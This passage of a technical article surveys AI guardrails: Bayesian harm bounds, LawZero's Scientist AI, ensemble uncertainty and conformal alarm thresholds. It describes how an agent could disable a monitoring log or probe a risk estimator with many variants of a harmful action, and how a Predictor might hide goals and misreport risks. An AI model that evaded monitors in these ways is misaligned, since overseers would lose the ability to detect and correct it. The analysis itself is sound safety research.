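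The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Suppose a coin is fair, a rival theory gives heads a probability of 90%, and both theories have a prior of one half, so W starts at 2. Heads lowers the posterior of the true theory to 0.36 and raises W to 2.8. Tails raises the posterior to 0.83 and lowers W to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, the expected value of W after the toss is (2.8 + 1.2) / 2 = 2, the same as before.

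This is no accident of the numbers. Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the average of all theories' probabilities for z, weighted by their posteriors. After observing z, W is multiplied by m(z) / p(z). The expected multiplier is

Σ p(z) × m(z) / p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1

where the sums run over the observations that are possible under the true theory. The expected value of W therefore never rises, which makes W a supermartingale (Lemma 4.1).

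Bengio and colleagues explain the next step by treating W as a share price. If the price is never expected to rise, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, one could make money on average by buying the share and selling it at that price. This bound is Ville's inequality, published in 1939. Applied to W, it implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior (Proposition 4.2). With a prior of one third and δ = 0.05, the posterior of the truth stays above about 1.67% with probability at least 95%. The guarantee covers all time steps, so the operator can check the posterior after every action without adding to the risk of error.

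The first bound on harm that follows from this, Proposition 4.3, is weak. It is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the prior of the truth. In the example, the bound is 0.03 / 0.0167 = 1.8, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

### The plausible set

Proposition 4.5 gives a better bound by leaving out implausible theories. The guardrail sorts the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those above it. The ratio of the posterior to this total is 1 for theory A, 0.25 / 0.95 ≈ 0.26 for B, and 0.05 for C. The guardrail then reports the highest probability of harm under any theory in this plausible set.

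If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at every time step. Whenever the set contains the true theory, the reported probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

| Estimate | Reported probability of harm | Confidence that the theorem provides |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 3.6% | none |
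| Plausible set, α = 0.1 | 2% | just under 70% |
| Plausible set, α = 0.04 | 60% | just under 88% |
| Plausible set, α = 0.016 | 60% | 95% |

For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.0167. Both 0.1 and 0.04 are too large. But 0.016 meets the condition and gives the same set as 0.04, so the theorem covers the 60% estimate but not the 2% estimate. With α = 0.1, the guardrail is less cautious than the plain average because it leaves out theory C.

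The 95% refers to the histories that the true theory could produce. An operator who trusted the prior could argue more directly that theories A and B have a combined posterior of 95%, so the probability of harm is at most 2% with 95% confidence. That argument requires the prior to be right about how likely each theory is. The theorem only requires the prior probability of the true theory to be at least as large as the operator assumes when choosing α. This is a much weaker condition, and it gives a looser bound of 60%.

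Further evidence can lower the bound. Suppose the agent checks the history of the branches and finds no changes for months. This finding has a probability of 90% under theories A and B and 10% under theory C. The posterior of theory C falls to 0.6%, which removes it from the set even at α = 0.016, and the bound falls to 2%. A high bound may therefore be a reason to look for more information before permanently blocking the deletion.

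### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown rewards. Each of the ten arms had ten visible features that were either 0 or 1, and there was a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where both its features and the hidden vector had a 1. Each reward varied around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden vectors corresponds to a theory.

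Each episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended if the bandit exploded, which happened when a reward exceeded a fixed threshold. The researchers set this threshold at the average reward one would expect from the best arm. Pulling an arm whose average reward equaled the threshold caused an explosion half the time, compared with 16% of the time for an arm one point below it and 2.3% for an arm two points below. The arms with the highest average rewards were therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The agent favored arms with high estimated rewards.

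Each guardrail forbade every arm whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a limit, and the episode ended if no arm was left. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four kinds of guardrail:

| Guardrail | Estimate that it compares with the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | probability under the true vector | almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Posterior predictive | average over the posterior | no deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than cheating |
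| Proposition 3.3 | probability under the theory with the largest product | few deaths and little reward |
| Proposition 4.5 | highest probability in the plausible set | few deaths and little reward with α near 0, frequent deaths with α near 1 |

The cheating guardrail's estimates are perfect, so the many deaths under it come from the limit. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, a 25-step episode has a 93% chance of ending in an explosion. Even with a limit of 1% per action, the risk per episode could reach 22%. An operator therefore has to set the limit for single actions far below the acceptable risk for a whole task.

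Higher values of α brought more reward and more deaths, up to a point. At a limit of 10%, the agent died so early with the highest values of α that its reward fell. With intermediate values, the plausible set performed about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

This is a weak result for the more complicated method, but the test favoured the average. The researchers drew the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the average was calibrated by design. The plausible set should help most when the prior assigns the wrong probabilities to the theories, and the experiment did not test this.

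The useful values of α also seem to lie outside the range the theorem covers. With 1,024 equally likely vectors, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005. At values near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. In a separate test without rejections or deaths, the estimates were high enough more often than the theorem guarantees, at least for larger values of α. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimates were usually too low when α was large. The overall figure was good because of less dangerous actions, for which a high enough estimate matters less.

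The calculations were exact because a computer can easily list 1,024 vectors and update the probability of each. With 100 features instead of ten, there would be about 10³⁰ vectors.

### A list that contains the truth

All the bounds require the prior to give the true theory nonzero probability. The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that this condition is as hard to check as safety itself. Checking it would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm might occur, and anyone who could show that would have little need for the bound.

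The post also goes slightly too far in stating that the guarantee has no approximate fallback if the condition fails. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, even if the true theory is not among those considered. But relative entropy measures how well a theory predicts the observations, and a theory can predict thousands of routine commands almost perfectly while being wrong about a deletion that destroys a colleague's work.

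The fallback can also be unstable. The paper gives the example of a fair coin and two theories that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose one gives heads a probability of 70% and the other 30%. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails is typical, and it puts the odds between the two theories at about 4,800 to 1. The posterior therefore concentrates almost entirely on one false theory, later on the other, and never settles. If an action is dangerous under only one of them, a guardrail with α = 0.016 would sometimes block it and sometimes allow it, depending on whether heads or tails is ahead at the time.

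A longer list of theories is more likely to contain a correct one. In a later paper from the same programme, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) still require the list to contain a correct theory. They argue that this is reasonable if theories can be computer programs of any length, since such programs could express every known scientific model.

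However, a longer list leaves less prior weight for each theory. Suppose the prior halves with every additional bit in a theory's description. A theory that takes 100 bits to write down then has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and 95% confidence requires α to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². With α this small, the plausible set would include theories that the data have almost ruled out, and some of them would probably predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope to avoid this with bounds that need only partial theories, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision, but they leave such bounds as an open problem.

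Overcaution is an open problem even when the list is short. Some theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Blocking makes this worse, because an action the guardrail never allows cannot produce the observations that would refute such a theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour so that the system can learn what is safe. This would help with routine work, but probably less with actions that no mentor has had reason to take.

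### Harm and the record of harm

The guardrail learns about harm from records that can be wrong, such as incident reports or a monitoring log. Suppose one theory correctly predicts when harm occurs, and a second predicts when the log will show harm. While the log works, both make the same predictions, so more data does not change the odds between them. If the log fails, the data favour the second theory. For example, suppose a harmful deletion leaves no trace in the log. If the first theory gave this outcome a probability of 10% and the second gave it 95%, the odds shift by a factor of 9.5 towards the second theory, which is wrong. An agent that learns to disable the log could therefore make the guardrail more confident that the agent's actions are safe.

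The plausible set is a partial defence. If α is small enough, the set will very probably contain both theories until the log first fails, and the guardrail uses the higher of their two harm estimates. If the correct theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can therefore block the first attempt to tamper. An average would count the correct theory's estimate only in proportion to that theory's posterior probability.

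This defence depends on what the developers count as harm. They need some process that produces information about harm, though not a complete written safety rule. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that process to future work. A language model could judge whether an outcome is harmful, though they note that its judgments may be unreliable. For instructions in ordinary language, they propose keeping several interpretations on the list, so that the guardrail also considers the strictest plausible reading of a vague rule.

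### Approximate posteriors

Nobody can list all the theories about a real agent's surroundings, so a practical guardrail would have to estimate the posterior, for example with an ensemble of models. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference, in which developers train a neural network to give approximate answers quickly instead of computing each one from scratch. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* argues that these estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power, without more data. If so, the bounds would get tighter as computers improve. But the theorems concern the exact posterior, and more computing power cannot add a theory that is missing from the list of theories.

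The plausible set is especially sensitive to approximation errors. Suppose a network gives theory C a posterior of 1% instead of the correct 5%, with the rest shared between theories A and B in the same proportions as before. The average probability of harm falls from 3.6% to 1.2%, while the plausible set at α = 0.016 no longer includes theory C, so its maximum falls from 60% to 2%. The guardrail therefore has to estimate small probabilities well, and these are the hardest to learn from data. The paper notes that estimating the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior alone.

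Such estimates must be consistent with one another to be correct, though consistency alone would not make them calibrated. If a network gives a 5% chance that a branch is in use, a 60% chance of harm if it is and a 0.5% chance if it is not, the probability of harm must be about 3.5%. If the network gives 1% as its direct estimate, at least one of its numbers is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests current frontier language models for this kind of consistency in cases where the model has to infer the unstated fact from evidence. It notes that earlier studies found language models breaking even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1.

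Errors become more dangerous when an agent can search for them. Suppose the estimator wrongly approves one in 1,000 versions of a harmful action, at random. An agent that tries one version has a 0.1% chance of approval, but trying 1,000 independent versions raises the chance of at least one approval to 63%. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. An operator could limit the number of attempts or treat repeated rejections as evidence about the agent, but neither would stop an agent that learned the loopholes during training.

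*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more general objection. It argues that filters cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model, so a guardrail would have to be about as intelligent as the system it oversees. But if a trustworthy system of that intelligence exists, it is unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted one. A partial answer is that a system built only to estimate probabilities does not do an agent's work, and companies already have agents they want to keep using. They would still have to pay to run two systems of similar size for every action.

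### LawZero's Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build a system called Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that it later received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

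The core of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would separate established facts from claims that somebody made. "The branch is unused" would enter the data as a fact only if a direct measurement or a proof supported it. Otherwise the data would record that a particular person wrote it on a particular date, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it is true. This separation is meant to let the Predictor learn from human text without imitating the goals or deceptions in it.

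The Predictor also serves as its own guardrail. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the probability at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, and the system withholds the answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define the rule this way: the system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. For an agent's action, the comparison would be with a safe default, such as leaving the branches alone.

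Log-odds make the rule strict about small risks. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts about as much as a rise from 10% to 53%, because both multiply the odds by ten. If leaving the branches alone carries a 0.1% risk of harm and deleting them carries an average risk of 3.6%, deleting them multiplies the odds of harm by about 37.

The 2026 rule uses the average over all theories instead of the highest estimate among theories in the plausible set. The 2026 paper also measures safety by the posterior, not by the unknown truth, and states that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. The 2024 bound addresses this problem directly, since it would be 60% for the deletion even if the data still favoured theory A.

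The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, that the Predictor itself might develop hidden goals and misreport risks to serve them. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors with similar prediction errors. The second is the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, but say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

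To illustrate the first quantity, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail must make 10,000 wrong judgments before severe harm follows. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share of dangerous Predictors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if the same flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. They present the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

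A Predictor's internal activations might also contain information about a danger that its reports omit. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) concedes that his approach does not fully solve this problem, but he expects that the system may omit such information but will not contradict it. This is enough for a guardrail only if the omissions show up as uncertainty and the operator blocks actions when the Predictor's output is uncertain. Confident reports that the deletion is safe would have to be rare when the Predictor's activations contain signs of danger.

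LawZero has published far more theory than measurements. The 2026 paper states what separating facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experiment, on whether language models can detect disturbances in their own activations, and no test of a guardrail. That month, Be Giant still described the honest guardrail as under construction. The exploding bandit, with its 1,024 theories, therefore appears to be the only published test of these harm bounds.

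## Ensembles of models as an approximation to a Bayesian posterior

A guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose needs a posterior, which they suggest estimating with an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task. The models should agree on questions that the training data settle and differ on those the data leave open. How well this works depends on what makes the models differ.

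### Why nobody computes the posterior exactly

For a neural network, the competing hypotheses are the possible settings of its weights w. Given training data D, Bayes' rule says

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

The top of the fraction is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, but the bottom is the sum of the top over every possible setting. TinyBERT, a very small language model, has 14.5 million weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of terms in the sum would have more than four million digits.

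A monitor does not need the whole posterior, though. A sample of S settings drawn from it would be enough:

P(harm | case, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ P(harm | case, w_s)

The usual substitute for a sample from the posterior is a deep ensemble. Developers train the same network several times on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, call deep ensembles a strong baseline but say they are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Each training run searches for one good set of weights, and nothing ensures that the runs end in each region of possible weights in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

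Bayesian low-rank fine-tuning takes less computation than training an ensemble of full models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained model's weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to some of its matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536 trainable numbers. Bayesian versions of LoRA estimate a distribution over these numbers and average the predictions from several draws from it.

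The substitute that needs the fewest resources is to ask one model with several prompts, or to use several models as judges. This works even if the operator cannot access the weights. But it uses no prior or posterior, so disagreement among the answers measures only how much the verdict depends on the wording or the choice of model.

### Five monitors with the same average

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data would remove, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself. For example, if a monitor sees only a delete command and the names of the branches, the same input will be harmful in some cases and not in others, however many examples the monitor has learned from. Showing it the history of the branches might resolve the ambiguity.

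An ensemble offers a way to separate the two. The entropy of a probability p measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 for a certain verdict and 1 for a probability of one half. For an ensemble,

entropy of the average probability = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Suppose five monitors score the deletion of the shared branches. All five might give 0.2, or four might give 0.02 and one 0.92.

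| | All five at 0.2 | Four at 0.02, one at 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total entropy | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.72 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Disagreement | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

An operator who sees only the average would treat the two situations alike. When all five monitors give 0.2, a sixth of the same kind would probably add little, so it makes more sense to find out more about the case, for instance by asking the user whether anybody still needs the branches. When one monitor gives 0.92, it may have detected something the others missed, or it may be wrong. The operator could have a stronger monitor or a person examine the action, then add the labelled case to the training data.

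This reading assumes that the entropy of each member's prediction reflects real ambiguity. Five monitors may also all output 0.2 because the same knowledge is missing from each of them, and the formula would then count this shared gap as ambiguity.

### What a deep ensemble measures

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, examined which sources of uncertainty a deep ensemble captures. They compared deep ensembles with the bootstrap, which retrains a model on randomly reweighted data to imitate collecting a different dataset. They proved that, under certain conditions, the disagreement among bootstrapped models approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows.

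This disagreement is the sum of a part due to the data and a part due to the randomness of training. The models in a deep ensemble are all trained on the same data, so the ensemble can capture only the part due to training. Jain and Bates measured both parts on four classification tasks and fitted lines to compare their sizes.

| Task | Training examples | Data part, relative to training part | Deep ensemble's disagreement, relative to training part |
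|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| AG News (articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The training part was larger in all four tasks, which Jain and Bates take to justify deep ensembles. The ratios imply that the ensemble captured about 88% of the bootstrap total for CIFAR-10 but only about half for the skin lesions. A monitor for a rare kind of harm may be closer to the skin-lesion task, since its developers often have few harmful examples.

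The proof also assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities. Jain and Bates concede that this assumption can be tenuous for deep networks. Bengio and colleagues' bound depends on a similar assumption, that the list of theories contains the true one.

### How much uncertainty the disagreement reveals

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, dropped that assumption. They studied how well language models predict the next piece of text, and measured the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the text that actually followed. Part of the loss is irreducible, because even a perfect model could not predict every word. For a calibrated model, the rest is epistemic uncertainty, and it splits into two parts:

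average loss of the members − irreducible loss = (average loss of the members − loss of the ensemble) + (loss of the ensemble − irreducible loss)

The first bracket is the improvement from combining the models. It is zero when they all agree, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part. The second bracket is the invisible part, which includes every error the members share. (They combine the models by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. The visible part then equals the average divergence between the combined prediction and the members' predictions.)

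The researchers studied 72 ensembles of public models, as well as a family of small models that they trained to predict text one character at a time. The members of the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi ensembles differ only in their random seed, while each Qwen ensemble pairs models from two generations. The researchers took the test text from web pages collected in August 2026 to limit overlap with the training data.

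Both parts shrink as models grow, roughly as a power of the number of parameters, but the invisible part shrinks faster. The fitted exponents imply these reductions when the models become ten times larger:

| Family | Reduction in visible part | Reduction in invisible part |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 37% | 48% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 30% | 45% |
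| Qwen | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level models | 17% | 32% |

Disagreement between ensemble members therefore reveals a larger share of the epistemic uncertainty in larger models, but the share is still small. In ensembles of public models trained with different random seeds, it ranged from about 5% for models with 7 million parameters to 15% for a pair with 6.9 billion.

The largest Delphi models, with 9.7 billion parameters, had an average loss of 0.446 per byte of text, and the ensemble of three had a loss of 0.435. If the irreducible loss is 0.334, the models' average reducible loss is 0.113, and combining them removed 0.011 of it. Correcting for the small number of members raises this reduction to 0.016, or 14% of the reducible loss. But nobody knows the irreducible loss, and 0.334 is the top of the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible. At the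 bottom of the range, 0.260, the share would be only 9%.

An operator who treated disagreement as all of a model's epistemic uncertainty would therefore underestimate that uncertainty by a factor of seven or more, at least for predicting web text. Disagreement could account for a larger or smaller share of the uncertainty when a model judges whether an action is harmful. The argument also assumes that the models are well calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that recalibrating their language models barely lowered the loss, but Liu and colleagues found large calibration errors in guard models.

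Disagreement between models may still be useful for ranking cases. Among the larger public models, it predicted where the models differed most from a stronger reference model better than a single model's entropy or a probe did. It was also several times higher on some specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary text. An operator who escalates cases above a fixed level of disagreement would have to reset that level after moving to larger monitors, which disagree less overall.

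### Why members make the same mistakes

Training networks with different random seeds does not correct a mistake in the training data. Suppose the judge that labelled the data marked every deletion as harmless if the user had asked for a clean-up. Five networks trained on these labels would probably all score the deletion of the shared branches at about 0.02. Their disagreement would be close to zero and their total entropy only about 0.14 bits, so the ensemble would look confident. A shared architecture can have the same effect, for example if none of the networks can read far enough back in the conversation to see a colleague's warning.

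Members that share part of their training are even more alike. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained character-level models together for a time and then let them continue separately. If the models share a fraction f of their training, the fraction of the disagreement that disappears is about

0.857 × f^0.445

Sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the disagreement, and sharing the first 90% removes about 82%. Adapters trained on one late checkpoint did worse still, with a half to a quarter of the disagreement of fully trained branches from the same checkpoint. By this formula, that leaves roughly 8% to 15% of what independent models would show. Guard models usually start from a pretrained language model, so five adapters on the same base may say little about errors that come from the base. (Other researchers have reported good diversity from such ensembles in classification,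 but compared them with models that also shared a pretrained base.)

When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded disagreement between ensemble members during training, the ensembles became more diverse, but the individual models became worse, which largely cancelled the gain from diversity.

Panels of different language models share errors too. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, their votes are worth about

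k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these unanimous errors came from overusing a single label.

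*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. An operator who treated a unanimous panel as ten separate pieces of evidence would double-count evidence, as R²-Guard does with similar classifiers.

### Calibrating the disagreement

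Developers choose settings such as the learning rate to make each model accurate, so we have no reason to expect the models to disagree by the right amount. Temperature scaling of the ensemble's average cannot correct the amount of disagreement. Both sets of five monitors average 0.2, so any correction of the average gives them the same new value.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, correct the members before averaging them. If z_m is the log-odds from member m and z̄ the average log-odds, the new log-odds are

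[z̄ + c₂ × (z_m − z̄)] / c₁

The constant c₁ works like a temperature and mainly adjusts the members' own uncertainty, while c₂ stretches or shrinks the differences between members. JUCAL chooses the pair that minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled cases.

With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5, the five monitors at 0.2 stay at 0.2, because there are no differences to shrink. In the other set, the four low scores rise to 0.037 and the high one falls to 0.48, so the average becomes 0.125. With c₂ = 0, every score in that set would move to the average log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of 0.068. If actions with a single high score are harmful less often in labelled cases than their average score would predict, JUCAL can learn this.

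Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on 12 text-classification datasets, using ensembles of fine-tuned language models with up to 770 million parameters. It lowered the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. On most of the datasets, an ensemble of five models with JUCAL outperformed an ensemble of 50 with temperature scaling, and it took about a tenth of the computation to run. JUCAL also improved the ranking of cases, while applying temperature scaling to the models' average prediction left the ranking unchanged.

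The calibration sets were rather large, and a monitor for rare harms may not have enough labelled cases to fit c₂ well. c₂ also cannot reveal an error on which all the members agree, because it scales the differences between members and in that case there are none.

### Bayesian fine-tuning and sampling

Bayesian methods require extra computation but do not always outperform a simple correction. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared Bayesian versions of LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning, deep ensembles and temperature scaling. On the question-answering tests that earlier papers had used, temperature scaling was competitive with the best Bayesian methods and needs one pass through the model instead of ten.

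The Bayesian methods did better with little training data, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. They also became less confident when the researchers added heavy noise to medical images, whereas models with ordinary fine-tuning stayed confident in their wrong answers. Temperature scaling again came close to the Bayesian methods. Samplawski and colleagues consider it simpler to get a well-calibrated classifier by collecting labelled cases and fitting a temperature.

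A model can be more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs and still be poorly calibrated on them. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports that C-LoRA, a Bayesian version of LoRA, had an expected calibration error between 4% and 17% on test questions like those it was trained on, but 26% on chemistry questions and 30% on physics questions after training on a different dataset.

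Sommer and Rügamer argue that researchers should instead sample from the posterior directly. A sampler moves through the possible weight settings and is designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It needs only relative probabilities, so p(D), the sum that is impossible to compute, cancels out. Sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as much computation as training. According to Sommer and Rügamer, it now takes about the same amount, once training has found a good starting point.

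They cite experiments in which sampling matched or beat deep ensembles on image networks with 11 and 22 million parameters. In another experiment, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters of a Llama 3 model. Sampling raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 with ordinary training to 0.95, but worsened the model's loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40.

The case for sampling the posterior is strongest for language models that choose one of a few labels, as in automated triage. A safety monitor fits this description. Sommer and Rügamer consider the benefit for open-ended text unclear, and they accept that nobody can guarantee a sampler has explored a large network's posterior properly. Each sample also requires a separate pass through the network, and some published methods need up to 1,000 times as much computation per prediction as a single network. Sampling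 only an adapter takes less computation, but all the samples then share the pretrained model and its errors.

### Tests on moderation and monitoring

There is little direct evidence on whether disagreement within an ensemble shows when a safety monitor is wrong. The closest studies, in content moderation, compare models' uncertainty with disagreement among people. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) used 1,000 test items from a hate-speech dataset that keeps each annotator's rating. The task was to find the quarter of items on which annotators disagreed most. A signal that does this well could be used to send contested comments to human reviewers, but it may miss comments that annotators agree on and the model gets wrong.

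*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be more confident about posts on which people disagree more. It may be most confident about satire, reclaimed slurs or coded language, so an operator who sends only low-confidence posts to human reviewers would miss these. In AI control, where weaker trusted models watch a stronger one, *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* found that weak monitors judged 25 records of sabotage slightly better after discussing them. The experiment tested how well the monitors detected sabotage, not whether their disagreement was a good measure of uncertainty.

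A direct test would take actions with the same average score but different amounts of disagreement between the models, and check how often each kind turned out to be harmful. Reliably distinguishing a harm rate of 12.5% from one of 20% would take nearly 400 labelled actions of each kind.

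## An alarm threshold set by conformal risk control

The operator has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alarm, whether it comes from a guard model, a set of logical rules or an ensemble. With enough labelled examples, the operator can set a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen level, even if the scores are not calibrated.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply this idea to text that a model is still producing. After every step, which can be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation, a signal such as a guard model's score rates the sequence so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold, which is the same at every step. The operator can then stop the model or pass the case to a stronger monitor or a person. (Schirmer and colleagues use scores for safety, so their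 alarm goes off when a score falls too low. The examples below use scores for harm, which only reverses the direction.)

### Why exchangeability is enough

A harmless sequence triggers a false alarm if its highest score is above the threshold. The operator therefore needs only that score from each sequence, however many steps the sequence has.

Suppose the operator has 99 harmless sequences for calibration, and a new harmless one arrives. The 100 sequences are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, so that every order is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because no card can be dealt twice.

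If the sequences are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new sequence's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. The operator can set the threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score. Four calibration sequences then score above the threshold, so the new sequence exceeds it exactly when it ranks in the top five. The false-alarm rate is therefore 5%. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it works for any signal.

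Conformal risk control turns this into a general rule. If k of n harmless calibration sequences would trigger an alarm at some threshold, the operator may use that threshold if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the target for the false-alarm rate. The best choice is the lowest threshold that meets the condition, because it catches the most harm. With 99 sequences and a 5% target, k can be at most 4. A 5% target needs at least 19 harmless sequences, because with 18 even k = 0 gives 1/19, or 5.3%.

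*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows why 1 is added to k. An operator who already knew the new sequence's score could pick the lowest threshold at which at most 5% of all 100 sequences trigger an alarm. The new sequence is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of triggering an alarm would be at most 5%. The real operator does not know the new score and therefore adds 1 to k, counting the new sequence as an alarm in case it is one. The resulting threshold is the same or higher, so the false-alarm rate is still at most 5%.

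The same proof covers graded losses as well as yes-or-no ones. For example, an operator could count a false alarm that interrupts an hour of work as 1 and a trivial one as 0.1. But the loss must never increase as the operator tightens the threshold in the chosen direction. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

### Average control and high confidence

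The 5% is an average over both calibration sets and new cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An operator has only one calibration set, and if its scores are unusually low, the threshold will be too low. With 99 independent sequences, the actual false-alarm rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. It is above 5% for 44% of calibration sets and above 8% for about one set in ten.

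*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) offers a stricter guarantee. The operator calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate at each threshold, then picks the lowest threshold for which the bound is below the target there and at every higher threshold. If the bounds are set at 90% confidence, at most one calibration set in ten will lead to a false-alarm rate above the target.

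Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound for this. If a share r of the n calibration sequences triggers an alarm, the bound is the highest rate R for which

min{exp[−n × h(r, R)], e × P(B ≤ nr)} ≥ δ

where

h(r, R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − R)]

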